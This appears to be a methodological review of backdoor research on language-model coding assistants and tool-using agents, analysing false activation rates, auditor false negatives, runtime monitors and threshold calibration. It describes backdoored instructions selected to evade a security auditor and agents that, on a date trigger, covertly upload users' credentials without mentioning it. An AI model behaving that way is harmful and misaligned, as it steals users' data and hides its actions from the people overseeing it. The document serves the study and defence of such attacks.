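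The published rates fit a set of 27 better than a set of 28. Mistral-Large's false activation rate on this task is 0.185, which is 5/27, whereas 5/28 would round to 0.179. Other rates in the comment-generation tests, such as 0.148 and 0.111, are also multiples of 1/27, as are the rates for vulnerability detection, including the maximum of 0.259 (7/27). The right denominator for judging the precision of these rates is therefore 27.

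The researchers repeated the comment-generation test with a different trigger, importing the requests library. The false activation rate ranged from 0 to 0.148 across the four models. With the original trigger and a different link as the target output, it ranged from 0 to 0.111. Mistral-Large had the highest rate with the new trigger and tied for the highest with the new link.

The attack success rate (ASR) matters more for a developer who uses Flask every day. It averaged 0.945 on this task, so that developer would get the link in about 19 of every 20 comments.

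### "Safe" as an ordinary mistake

A clean assistant would practically never invent the look-alike link, so whenever the link appears on a sample that doesn't involve Flask, it is evidence of the backdoor. The vulnerability-detection samples all belong to known types of weakness, so the label "safe" is presumably wrong for each of them. But a clean assistant can make that mistake too, so the rate at which it does is needed as a baseline.

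With a benign instruction, the assistants answered "safe" for at most one in 27 trigger-free inputs (a rate of 0 or 0.037, depending on the setting). Mistral-Large's rate of 0.259 is seven in 27, so the errors seen with a benign instruction could account for at most one of the seven. The benign assistants had an average accuracy of 0.463, so they were wrong on more than half of the inputs, but they rarely erred by calling the code safe.

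The attack success rate (ASR) needs its own baseline because the trigger might produce the target output even without a backdoor. For instance, odd syntax in a program could confuse a clean model into overlooking a weakness. A control called "Trigger-Only" tests for this by giving inputs that meet the trigger condition to an assistant with a clean instruction. The target output appeared in at most 7.5% of cases on any model and test, so subtracting this baseline from the ASR, as one would subtract a clean model's rate for a text classifier, changes little.

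Together, these controls fill all four combinations of instruction and input. For vulnerability detection, the rates of the answer "safe" were:

| Instruction | Input without the trigger | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 to 0.037 | 0.037 on average |
| Backdoored (selected) | up to 0.259 | 0.927 on average |

The benign instruction is an imperfect control because it differs from the backdoored ones in general quality as well as in the backdoor. The backdoored assistants had an average accuracy of 0.576 on clean inputs, 11 points above the benign ones, and they also did better on comments and on code for web pages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the backdoored instructions being written with more care than the generic benign one. This difference in quality alone could change how often an assistant says "safe". A closer control would be the backdoored instruction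 with only the hidden rule removed.

### Five audits and 27 inputs

Every FNR in the paper is a multiple of 0.2, because the researchers ran each audit five times. With so few runs, the exact binomial interval for each FNR is wide, even if the runs are independent.

| Audits evaded | FNR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 5% to 85% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 15% to 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 28% to 99% |
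| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 48% to 100% |

An instruction that escaped all five audits could still have a true detection rate of 50%. Comparisons between single results are just as weak. Suppose one attack evades five of five audits and another evades two of five. If the two attacks were equally easy to catch, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur one time in six. The overall advantage of the selected instructions is more convincing than any single result because it recurs across many combinations of model and test.

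The five runs were probably not independent in any useful sense. They used the same model, question and text, and the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, was set to zero, so there was almost no source of variation. The runs therefore measure whether the auditor is consistent about one instruction. A platform would need to test many different instructions to estimate what share of them would get through.

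With four models and four tests, there were presumably 16 selected instructions. Even if auditors had missed all 16 in every run, the lower limit for the FNR would be 79%, and only if the 16 were a fair sample of the instructions a platform will face. FNRs can also differ widely between instructions. One variant in the paper, which the researchers still selected against the audit but under otherwise looser requirements, had an FNR of 0 on three of the four tests with Mistral-Large, while the main instructions for the same model and tests had FNRs between 0.6 and 1.0.

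The repeated runs do show that the rule for combining verdicts matters. An FNR of 0.8 means that the auditor flagged the instruction once in five runs. A platform that audited every instruction five times and rejected it after a single flag would have caught that one, and only instructions with an FNR of 1.0 would have passed. Kutsyk and Zieliński count their self-reports in this way, with a success whenever any of five answers to a question is right. The stricter rule also multiplies false alarms. If f is the false-alarm rate of one audit and the audits are independent, the rate for five is:

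1 − (1 − f)^5

A false-alarm rate of 5% would become 23%. The clean instructions in the paper never caused an alarm, but there were only a handful of them. Even if five clean verdicts on a single instruction were independent, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would still be 52%.

False activation rates are based on more trials. For 0 of 27 inputs, the upper confidence limit is 13%, so a reported rate of 0.000 is compatible with a misfire on one in eight ordinary requests. At that rate, a programmer who sends 30 requests a day would see several misfires a day. For the highest rate, 7 of 27, the confidence interval runs from 11% to 46%.

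An audit of many different items gives a firmer result. In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 100 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. It flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 benign ones. They calculate from Wilson intervals that the FNR could still be about 5% and the false-alarm rate about 15%. The report of no false alarms also conflicts with the paper's precision (the share of flagged items that are really malicious), which is given as 0.96 but would have to be 1.00. With 78 correct flags, 0.96 implies about three false alarms, or 14% of the benign skills.

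### Selection and scoring by the same auditor

The selected instructions had been through an audit before the researchers calculated their FNR. If the same auditor was used both times, a high FNR is partly to be expected, because the instructions had already been tested against that auditor.

The auditor used for scoring appears to be the same one used in the selection, namely the model underlying each assistant. The paper calls both "the security auditor" and defines the FNR as the share of backdoored instructions that this auditor does not flag. It also attributes the high FNR directly to the auditor's part in the selection. The exact audit question may have differed between the two stages.

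The numbers fit this reading. An instruction had to escape all five audits to be selected, which is an FNR of 1.0, but some of the final values are only 0.6 or 0.8. Luck could explain part of the drop. An instruction that evades an auditor 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five audits (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and it would pass four of five new audits on average. The lower values could also arise if the wording of the audit changed or if the researchers kept instructions that had not met the requirement.

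The four models' FNRs are also hard to compare. If each model audited the instructions for its own assistant, a high FNR can result from either a well-hidden backdoor or a lenient auditor. Chen and colleagues observe that Mistral-Large was less sensitive than the others as an auditor. When Hossain and colleagues had four models audit the same labelled skills, detection rates ranged from 35% to 95%.

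An auditor that had no part in the selection would give a better estimate. The closest test in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* applies three existing defences to the GPT-5.4 instructions. One was ONION, the perplexity filter from the classifier experiments. In another, the auditor inspected the instruction twice, reasoning explicitly about triggers and targets the second time, and raised an alarm if either inspection found something. In the third, one model played several reviewers.

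| Test | ONION, FNR | Double inspection, FNR | Several reviewers, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Comment generation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Code generation, web pages | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Code generation, databases | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

No defence missed an instruction in all five runs. The FNRs are lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 of the main audits, which would be expected if the selection had fitted the instructions to one particular auditor, but differences of one or two runs in five are weak evidence. GPT-5.4 also seems to have been the auditor again in at least two of the defences, so the defences are not fully independent of the selection. The ONION results are puzzling because a perplexity filter should give the same text the same score every time. An FNR of 0.4 or 0.8 suggests that something besides the filter changed between runs.

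None of these results gives the false negative rate (FNR) of an auditor that the attacker could not test instructions on beforehand. A platform would want that rate if it knew nothing about how the attacker selected an instruction.

### Perfect stealth without a working backdoor

Two results for Mistral-Large on vulnerability detection show why the FNR and the false activation rate can't be interpreted without the ASR. The first row is for the main selected instruction, and the second is for a variant selected without checking whether the backdoor worked.

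| Instruction | FNR | False activation rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | 1.000 | 0.259 | 0.818 |
| Variant | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 |

As far as the test can show, the variant has no working backdoor. It gave the target output on only 3.7% of triggered inputs, which is the average rate for assistants with a benign instruction on this task. It is the better hidden of the two on the first two measures, since the auditor never flagged it and it had no false activations, but a harmless assistant would also have no false activations.

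Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. In tests of vulnerability detection in other programming languages, the ASR for Claude Sonnet on C++ was 0.048, or one sample in 21. That is below the 0.075 that the trigger alone could reach in the main tests, though the paper counts it among the "non-trivial" results. Self-reports also depend on whether the backdoor works. Kutsyk and Zieliński tracked a model as it learned to answer in French whenever a trigger appeared. While the trigger had little effect on the language of the answers, the model described the behaviour in response to at most 8% of the questions. Once the trigger worked reliably, the share rose above 50%.

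The auditor's five NO-BACKDOOR verdicts on the Mistral-Large variant are false negatives if an instruction counts as backdoored because somebody wrote it for that purpose, but they are correct if the label depends on what the assistant does.

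## Tool-using agents and the choice of trigger-free queries

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's structured requests, known as tool calls, such as searching the web or running a command. In a backdoored agent, the target output can be a tool call that sends the user's private data to an attacker. As with the look-alike link in the coding assistants, the baseline rate should be practically zero, so activations are easy to count. Choosing the trigger-free queries is harder, and two studies from 2026 used very different ones.

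### Five thousand general queries

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, a trigger is a set of one to five words from a specialist subject, and the backdoor is meant to activate when a query contains all of them in any order. One trigger, aimed at people who stream video, combines "OBS", a recording program, with "Twitch", a streaming site. Others concern dementia care and machine-learning coursework. The researchers counted an activation when the agent looked up the user's stored details and then sent a request to the attacker's address. For each configuration, they ran 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public collection of machine-written instructions.

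The attack success rate was between 94.3% and 98.8%. The false activation rate fell as the trigger got longer. The table converts some of the published rates into counts and exact binomial intervals.

| Trigger length and model | False activation rate | Count in 5,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, 7-billion-parameter model | 1.2% | 60 | 0.9% to 1.5% |
| One word, 20-billion-parameter model | 0.8% | 40 | 0.6% to 1.1% |
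| Two words, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.3% | 15 | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Five words, all three models | 0.1% | 5 | 0.03% to 0.23% |

The counts are approximate because each rate is an average over three runs, rounded to one decimal place. A rate of 0.1% could correspond to an average of about three to seven activations per run. If all three runs used the same 5,000 queries, they also don't amount to 15,000 independent trials.

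The researchers chose trigger words that are more than ten times as common in texts on the subject as in general web text, partly so that people outside the target group would not set off the backdoor. Alpaca queries are general text, so few of them should contain even one of these words. The low rates are therefore good evidence about people outside the target group, but weak evidence about a streamer who mentions OBS every day and Twitch only sometimes.

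Longer triggers make this gap wider. A two-word trigger has two incomplete combinations of its words, and a five-word trigger has 30 (2^n − 2 for n words, excluding the empty and full sets). Any of these might activate the backdoor, as with the fragments of the 2021 film-review trigger. A five-word backdoor that needed only two of its words could still have a false activation rate of 0.1% on Alpaca. The finding that longer triggers cause fewer false activations therefore holds for general queries but may not hold for queries from the people the attacker is targeting.

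Some of the activations counted as false positives may be true positives. One of the two-word triggers is "memory" with "care", so a question about how to care for a memory-foam mattress contains both words and belongs with the triggered inputs. Researchers can avoid this misclassification by searching the control set for the trigger words before counting activations.

### The same requests in a different year

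*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run commands for software engineers. The trigger is a date in 2026 in the system prompt. The target output is an extra command, alongside the one the user asked for, that uploads the user's credentials.

The test conversations come in two versions that differ only in the year in the system prompt. Each model ran on 1,000 conversations of each version. Six backdoored models, three with four billion parameters and three with eight billion, had an ASR between 99.6% and 99.9%. Their false activation rates ranged from 0.00% to 0.60%, or zero to six conversations. The confidence interval is 0% to 0.37% for zero activations and 0.2% to 1.3% for six, so the differences between the six models are mostly too small to interpret. Four clean models, two of which had the same training without the poisoned half, never made the upload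 in either version.

These rates apply to greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), in which the model always picks its most probable next word. Many applications use a higher temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, the false activation rate of the worst model rose from 0.60% to an average of 1.08% over ten runs. At 2.0, higher than most people would use, it reached 4.12%.

The trigger-free conversations are dated 2018, 2020, and 2022 to 2025, so they include the year just before the trigger, but Pallakonda and colleagues report only one rate for all six years combined. Each year should account for about 167 of the 1,000 conversations. If all six of the worst model's false activations happened in conversations dated 2025, its rate for that year would be 6 out of 167, or 3.6%, compared with 0.6% overall. Even for the model with no false activations, the upper limit on the 2025 rate is about 2.2%.

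None of the conversations has a date after 2026. The paper describes the backdoor as active once the date "reaches" the chosen year, which suggests that it stays active afterwards, but the models may have learned to respond only to 2026. A conversation dated 2027 would show which rule they learned. An activation in 2027 would count as false only if the researcher defines the trigger as 2026 alone. The models saw all six trigger-free years in training, so it would also be useful to test other years, such as 2019 and 2021.

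### What a user could notice when the backdoor activates

Pallakonda and colleagues use two more measures for triggered conversations. Reveal is the share of triggered responses in which the agent's reply to the user mentions the upload. Bundling is the share of activations in which the agent also makes the tool call the user wanted.

All six models had a reveal rate of 0.00% under greedy decoding. By contrast, the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses when the researchers gave it the same tool call and result, so an agent that doesn't mention such a call is behaving abnormally. The researchers searched the replies for text specific to the upload command, then checked the matches by hand. The manual check removes false matches, but it can't recover mentions that the search missed, such as "I also backed up your settings". The true reveal rate could therefore be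 somewhat higher than zero.

In 95.2% to 97.0% of activations, the agent bundled the upload with the call that the user had asked for. In the rest, about 30 to 48 per model, it made the upload without that call. Pallakonda and colleagues consider these the most visible failures, since a user waiting for a result has a reason to check what the agent did.

Both measures describe the agent's output, and neither involved human participants. They also cover only conversations with the trigger, so they don't show whether the agent is more or less open about the backdoor when it activates by mistake in a conversation dated 2025.

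### Detection results

Of the four detection methods in *SilentCall*, the runtime monitor needs the least access. It inspects each tool call before the software carries it out. A small classifier labels the call safe, warning or critical, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies a critical call. The test pool contained 3,181 malicious calls and 6,826 legitimate ones.

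| Monitor | Malicious calls missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 16.35% |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 1.73% |
| Classifier, then gpt-5-nano | 0 | 0.67% |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2 | 0.73% |

*SilentCall* uses "FPR" both for these false-alarm rates and for the backdoor's false activation rate. The 1.73% in its abstract is the monitor's false-alarm rate. An agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would set off that monitor three or four times a day, if its calls resemble those in the pool.

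The FNR of zero is weaker evidence than 3,181 trials would usually provide, because every malicious call is the same upload command in a different conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval for this reason. The monitor recognized one command in many contexts, but other commands would need their own test. The legitimate calls are more varied, but they also repeat. The classifier's 1,116 false alarms came from 544 different commands.

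The smallest judge missed two malicious calls, both when users were asking about credentials for the storage service that the upload used. The classifier had flagged both calls, but the judge overrode the flags. The hard cases for a monitor are therefore malicious calls that resemble the user's request, much as near-trigger inputs are the hard cases for a backdoor.

Another method uses false activations to detect backdoors. The auditor runs the model three times on each of 1,000 trigger-free prompts at a temperature of 2.0 and flags the model if the upload appears in more than 0.5% of the 3,000 trials. The six backdoored models had upload rates between 2.06% and 4.12%, so the auditor flagged them all. The clean models produced no uploads in 12,000 trials.

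Those 12,000 trials come from only two clean models, one of each size, so they are weak evidence of how often the auditor would flag other clean models. False alarms are hardly possible when the auditor searches for the exact command, but a real auditor would not know the command in advance. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that the classifier from the runtime monitor could recognize it instead, but they did not test this. The classifier flags about 16% of legitimate calls, so a clean model would no longer score zero, and a signal of 2 to 4% could be hard to distinguish from these false alarms.

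Two methods compare the suspect model with a clean one trained in the same way. Weights had moved further from the original in the backdoored models than in the clean ones, by a factor of 2.20 for the smaller size and 1.46 for the larger. Scores on standard safety and factuality benchmarks did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

### What each control set isolates

The Alpaca queries estimate how often an ordinary person who is not discussing the trigger's subject would encounter the target output. They can't show what the backdoor responds to, because they differ from the triggered queries in subject, wording and probably how often they call for a tool. A backdoor that responded to every question about video streaming, with or without the trigger words, would still have a high ASR on the triggered queries and a low false activation rate on Alpaca. The 28 coding samples without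 Flask have the same weakness.

The two versions of each matched conversation make the same requests and differ only in the year, so the year must cause any systematic difference in output. For the worst model, the target output appeared in 99.7% of conversations dated 2026 and 0.6% of those with earlier dates, so the date raised the rate by about 99 percentage points. All the conversations are software-engineering tasks with at least one command, so they can't be used to estimate the rates for other kinds of request, such as planning a holiday.

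Researchers could also build matched pairs for the word triggers by replacing "Twitch" in each query about OBS and Twitch with the name of another streaming site and leaving the rest unchanged. These queries would be both matched and near-trigger, and would test whether the backdoor needs both words.

Trigger-free queries also need to match triggered ones when the trigger arrives through the agent's tools. In the coding agents studied in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the trigger appears in the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file that the agent has opened. The researchers suspect that a model can learn to respond to the arrival of a tool result instead of the trigger inside it. A control set of plain questions would miss this error because it contains no tool results. The control needs tasks in which the agent receives, at the same point, a tool result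 without the trigger.

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and each step is another opportunity for a false activation. If the steps are independent, a false activation rate of 0.1% per step gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false activation in a 50-step task. A rate per step therefore can't be compared with a rate per conversation unless the number of steps is known.

The choice of target output can change the result just as much. *AGENTQ* (2026), which studies backdoors that take effect when someone compresses a model to save memory, measures false activation in two ways on trigger-free inputs. The rate was 0.00 for calls to the attacker's tool, in every model and compression format, but for malicious arguments (the values that the agent passes to a tool) it averaged about 0.09, or one input in eleven, and reached 0.13. The paper concludes that the backdoor is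 "silent on normal traffic", which fits the first measure but not the second. A clean model's rate on the same inputs would show how many of those arguments are ordinary mistakes.

### From rates per kind of query to a deployment rate

A deployed agent receives a mixture of queries, and its overall false activation rate depends on the mixture. Let wₖ be the share of trigger-free queries that belong to kind k, and fₖ the false activation rate for that kind. The shares add up to 1, and the deployment rate is:

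Deployment rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ

Here m is the number of kinds. The invented example below is for a two-word trigger and 100,000 trigger-free queries.

| Kind of query | Share | False activation rate | Queries | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 0.01% | 90,000 | 9 |
| On the trigger's subject, with neither word | 9.5% | 0.2% | 9,500 | 19 |
| Containing one of the two words | 0.5% | 40% | 500 | 200 |
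| Total | 100% | 0.228% | 100,000 | 228 |

Only one query in 200 contains part of the trigger, but these queries cause 88% of the false activations. The false activation rate in deployment is about 23 times the rate for general queries, yet a control set of 5,000 general queries would have a 61% chance of producing no false activations.

Drawing 5,000 queries at random from the real mixture would give an unbiased estimate, but only about 25 of them would contain part of the trigger. It is more efficient to test each kind separately and combine the results with the weights. If nₖ is the number of queries tested for kind k and the weights are known, the standard error of the deployment rate is:

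√[ w₁²f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + … + wₘ²fₘ(1 − fₘ)/nₘ ]

In the example, a sample of 4,000 general queries, 500 on the subject and 500 with one trigger word gives a standard error of 0.026 percentage points, compared with 0.067 points for a random sample of 5,000 queries.

Logs of real conversations are the obvious source for the weights. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted how often particular words appear in three collections of English conversations. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, while UltraChat and ChatAlpaca are largely machine-generated. The table gives the share of conversation rounds that contain each word at least once.

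| Word | WildChat | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| python | 3.94% | 0.96% | 1.42% |
| proxy | 0.256% | 0.042% | 0.020% |
| dormant | 0.193% | 0.057% | 0.020% |

The share for "dormant" is almost ten times as high in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca. An error of that size in the share would matter more than the sampling error. If queries with one trigger word made up 0.05% of the mixture in the example instead of 0.5%, the deployment rate would fall from 0.228% to about 0.048%. A specialist product could differ from all three collections by much more.

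Single-word frequencies are also not enough to weight triggers with several words. If "python" and "proxy" were independent, both would appear in about 0.01% of WildChat rounds. People who ask about proxies are probably more likely to be programming, so the true share could be higher, up to 0.256%, the frequency of "proxy" itself. To get the right weight, a researcher has to count how often the words appear together in the logs, ideally only in users' messages if the trigger has to come from the user.

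The mixture can also change over time. For the date backdoor, every request on a given day carries the same year. For an agent deployed throughout December 2025, the relevant figure is the false activation rate for 2025 alone, but the pooled rate in *SilentCall* gives that year a weight of about one sixth. From 1 January 2026, every query contains the trigger, so the user's exposure jumps from the false activation rate to the ASR.

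## Auditors that return a score instead of a verdict

The auditors of the coding assistants answered yes or no. Many other auditors score how suspicious an item looks, and whoever runs the auditor chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also causes more false alarms.

Auditors that flag everything and auditors that flag nothing both occur in practice. *LongPIBench* (2026) tests nine detectors of prompt injection, which is text that an attacker places in a document to override a model's instructions. On each of its four tasks, two of the detectors had an FNR of 0% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Another two had no false alarms and missed every attack.

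### Thresholds, ROC curves and AUROC

Suppose an auditor gives these invented scores to ten clean items and five backdoored ones:

| Items | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Backdoored | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 |

Each threshold gives a different pair of error rates:

| Flag scores above | False-alarm rate | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 60% |
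| 0.60 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 30% | 0% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate, which is 100% minus the FNR, against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one backdoored and one clean item, and the backdoored item scores higher in 44 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. A perfect auditor has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

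The AUROC gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, including ones that no deployer would accept. A second auditor might score four of the backdoored items above every clean item and the fifth above only four of the clean items. It would also score the backdoored item higher in 44 of the 50 pairs. But at a threshold that produces no false alarms, its FNR would be 20%, compared with 60% for the first auditor.

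Many papers therefore also report the FNR, or the true positive rate, at a fixed false-alarm rate such as 1% or 5%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses 1% for detectors that screen everything an agent's tools return, because most of that material is harmless. It chooses each threshold on the same clean items it uses for the test, which a deployer cannot do because they have to choose the threshold in advance. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

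### Auditing a classifier through its explanations

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* scores language models that classify texts and explain their answers. A trigger can change the label without adding anything to the text that justifies the change, so the explanation may have little to do with what the text says.

The auditor asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary of its answer, then computes two numbers between 0 and 1. G₁ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the text. G₂ is the highest similarity between the summary and any single clause of the text, on a standard measure that gives rarer words more weight. The suspicion score is:

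Score = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

If three of a summary's four content words come from the text and G₂ is 0.60, the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A summary that shares no words with the text scores 1.

Setting the threshold requires only clean texts. The researchers ran the classifier on 256 of them, grouped them by predicted label, and used the 95th percentile of the scores in each group as that group's threshold, for a target false-alarm rate of 5%. They used the predicted label because the auditor won't know the true label of a new text.

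The tests covered five datasets, four kinds of trigger and two models with seven billion parameters each. The results for each of the 40 combinations are averages over three training runs, with 200 clean test texts and 300 triggered ones per run. Before the audit, the ASR was at least 98.7%. The residual ASR in the table is the share of all triggered texts that get the target label without raising an alarm.

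| Dataset | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Residual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.995 to 1.000 | 2.2% to 3.0% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.996 to 1.000 | 1.7% to 3.2% | 0% to 0.6% |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0% to 0.2% | 0% |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 0.983 to 0.995 | 2.5% to 3.7% | 1.3% to 1.9% |
| AG News, Mistral model | 0.993 to 0.996 | 3.0% to 3.7% | 1.0% |
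| AG News, Qwen model | 0.749 to 0.994 | 2.2% to 3.3% | 1.2% to 50.3% |

The residual ASR is close to the FNR here only because nearly every triggered text got the target label. If a backdoor has an ASR of 30%, its residual ASR can't exceed 30% even when the auditor flags nothing.

The worst result, an AUROC of 0.749 and a residual ASR of 50.3%, was for the Qwen model with the type of three-word trigger that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021. With the same trigger and dataset, the Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.996 and a residual ASR of 1.0%. The researchers conclude that the failure comes from the Qwen model's self-explanations, and that triggers written as natural sentences are not generally hard to detect.

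The false-alarm rates are less certain to stay below 5% in use, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the thresholds were set. According to the main text, this auditor's thresholds came from the 256 calibration texts, but according to an appendix, the researchers set every detector's threshold on the clean test texts themselves. In that case, the measured false-alarm rate could not have exceeded 5%. A smaller experiment with the Qwen model did set the thresholds on the calibration texts. When the auditor averaged the scores of five summaries per text, its false-alarm rates in four tests were between 3.0% and 7.0%.

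A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at the chosen threshold. In the comparison with other detectors, Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, had an AUROC of 0.924 on a test with toxic comments. At the threshold set for a 5% false alarm target, it had no false alarms and a residual ASR of 100%. This is probably because of tied scores. Suppose that every triggered text gets the highest possible score, and so do 15% of the clean texts. The AUROC is then 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925, but no threshold gives 5% false alarms. A deployer can either flag the highest score and accept 15% false alarms, which some might tolerate, or flag nothing.

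None of the attackers in the 40 combinations were adaptive, meaning they trained the backdoor to change the label but did not try to influence the explanation. The researchers state that the results are no guarantee against an attacker who knows about the audit. In a separate test on AG News, the backdoors in the Qwen model also controlled the explanation, and the AUROC fell to between 0.365 and 0.565. An AUROC below 0.5 means triggered texts tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the residual ASR was 69% to 92%.

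A longer audit of up to 12 queries per text also prompts the classifier to quote its evidence and checks whether the quotations alone lead to the same label. It reduced the residual ASR to 46–63% at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers consider this too high for automatic blocking, though the score could still help select texts for human review.

### Why small calibration sets miss their target

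A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several positions at a time, in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses this ability to fill blanks to score prompts. It blanks out each token (a word or part of one) of the prompt in turn, then measures how much the predicted answer changes and how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the missing token. It multiplies the two to get the token's score, and the highest token score is the prompt's score.

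To target a false-alarm rate of 5%, the researchers scored 50 clean prompts and used the third-highest score as the threshold (5% of 50 is 2.5, which they rounded up). On models with no backdoor, the false-alarm rates in all eight settings were above the target, ranging from 5.2% to 7.6% with an average of 6.3%.

An excess of about this size follows from the calibration rule. Let N be the number of calibration prompts and k the rank of the score that serves as the threshold, so N is 50 and k is 3. Now score one new clean prompt. If all 51 prompts are independent draws from the same population and no scores tie, the new prompt is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51. It causes a false alarm if it beats the third-highest calibration score, which happens exactly when it is among the top three of the 51:

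Expected false-alarm rate = k / (N + 1) = 3/51 = 5.9%

If the researcher checks the threshold on the same 50 calibration prompts used to set it, the false-alarm rate appears to be 4%, because only two of those prompts score above it. Setting the threshold at the second-highest score instead would lower the expected rate to 2/51, or 3.9%.

The rate in any one deployment can be much further from the target, because it depends on which 50 prompts the deployer happened to use. Over repeated calibrations, the true false-alarm rate follows the distribution Beta(k, N + 1 − k). Its standard deviation is:

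√[ k(N + 1 − k) / ((N + 1)²(N + 2)) ] = √[ (3 × 48) / (51² × 52) ] = 3.3 percentage points

About 95% of calibrations give a rate between 1.3% and 13.7%, and one in nine gives a rate above 10%. The published range of 5.2% to 7.6% is much narrower, presumably because each figure is an average over many random splits of the prompts. A single test on 50 prompts could only produce multiples of 2%, and neither 5.2% nor 7.6% is one.

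Larger calibration sets reduce both the excess and the spread:

| Clean calibration prompts | Rank of the threshold for a 5% target | Expected false-alarm rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3rd | 5.9% | 3.3 points |
| 250 | 13th | 5.2% | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 50th | 5.0% | 0.7 points |

With 250 calibration prompts, the researchers measured an average rate of 4.6% on one backdoored model, within half a standard deviation of the expected rate.

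A lower target for the false-alarm rate requires more clean data. *PVDetector* (2026), on prompt injection, sets its thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 1% using 100 clean queries. If the threshold is the second-highest score, only one of the 100 queries exceeds it, but the expected rate on new queries is 2/101, about twice the target. Setting a separate threshold for each label also leaves less data for each one. The explanation-based auditor has 256 calibration texts, but AG News has four labels, so each threshold is based on about 64 texts if the labels are equally common. The auditor can set a label's threshold from as few as four texts. Even if that threshold is the highest of the four scores, the expected false-alarm rate for the label is 1/5, or 20%.

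The formula also assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Length alone can violate this assumption when a detector scores many parts of a text and keeps the highest score. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that if each part has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the parts are treated as independent, a 2,000-word document with 402 overlapping parts has a 98% chance of at least one. In the paper's experiments, the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold rose with length while the AUROC stayed above 0.99, so the detector still ranked documents well but the threshold was too low for longer ones. The effect was small for the masked diffusion detector, whose false-alarm rate at a single threshold was 2.4% on the shortest prompts and between 3.9% and 7.0% on longer ones.

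### ConfGuard and the cost of a fixed threshold

*ConfGuard* avoids calibration by using the same thresholds everywhere. It checks a model's answer as it is generated and raises an alarm when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. A backdoored model that has learned a fixed target sentence tends to produce it with almost no uncertainty, whereas ordinary text usually has more than one plausible continuation somewhere within ten tokens.

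The researchers tested three models with five backdoors each. The clean inputs were the trigger-free halves of the test sets from SIQA and CommonsenseQA, two collections of common-sense questions, and UltraChat, a collection of conversations. The table gives averages over the five backdoors.

| Model | SIQA, FNR / false alarms | UltraChat, FNR / false alarms | CommonsenseQA, FNR / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
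| Llama | 0.6% / 1.7% | 0.7% / 5.3% | 3.0% / 7.8% |
| Deepseek | 0.2% / 9.4% | 0.3% / 3.8% | 2.3% / 8.7% |
| Qwen | 0.3% / 1.4% | 1.2% / 6.0% | 5.9% / 18.6% |

The false negative rate is low throughout, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.08% to 27.57% across individual tests, which is too much variation for an operator to plan around. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen CommonsenseQA or similar data in training, which would make it unusually confident on clean questions. That can't explain the differences between backdoors in the same model. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's false-alarm rate was 0.08% when the trigger was a grammatical structure and 21.95% when it was Shakespearean style. Because the test questions were the same, the training that installed each backdoor must also have changed how confidently the model answers clean questions.

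The best thresholds also differed between datasets. For Llama, the researchers put the best run length at about 14 tokens on SIQA and UltraChat but about 9 on CommonsenseQA. To find these values, they needed labelled triggered inputs, which a deployer would not have. A deployer could still measure false alarms on their own clean prompts and adjust the run length to keep the false alarm rate within a chosen limit.

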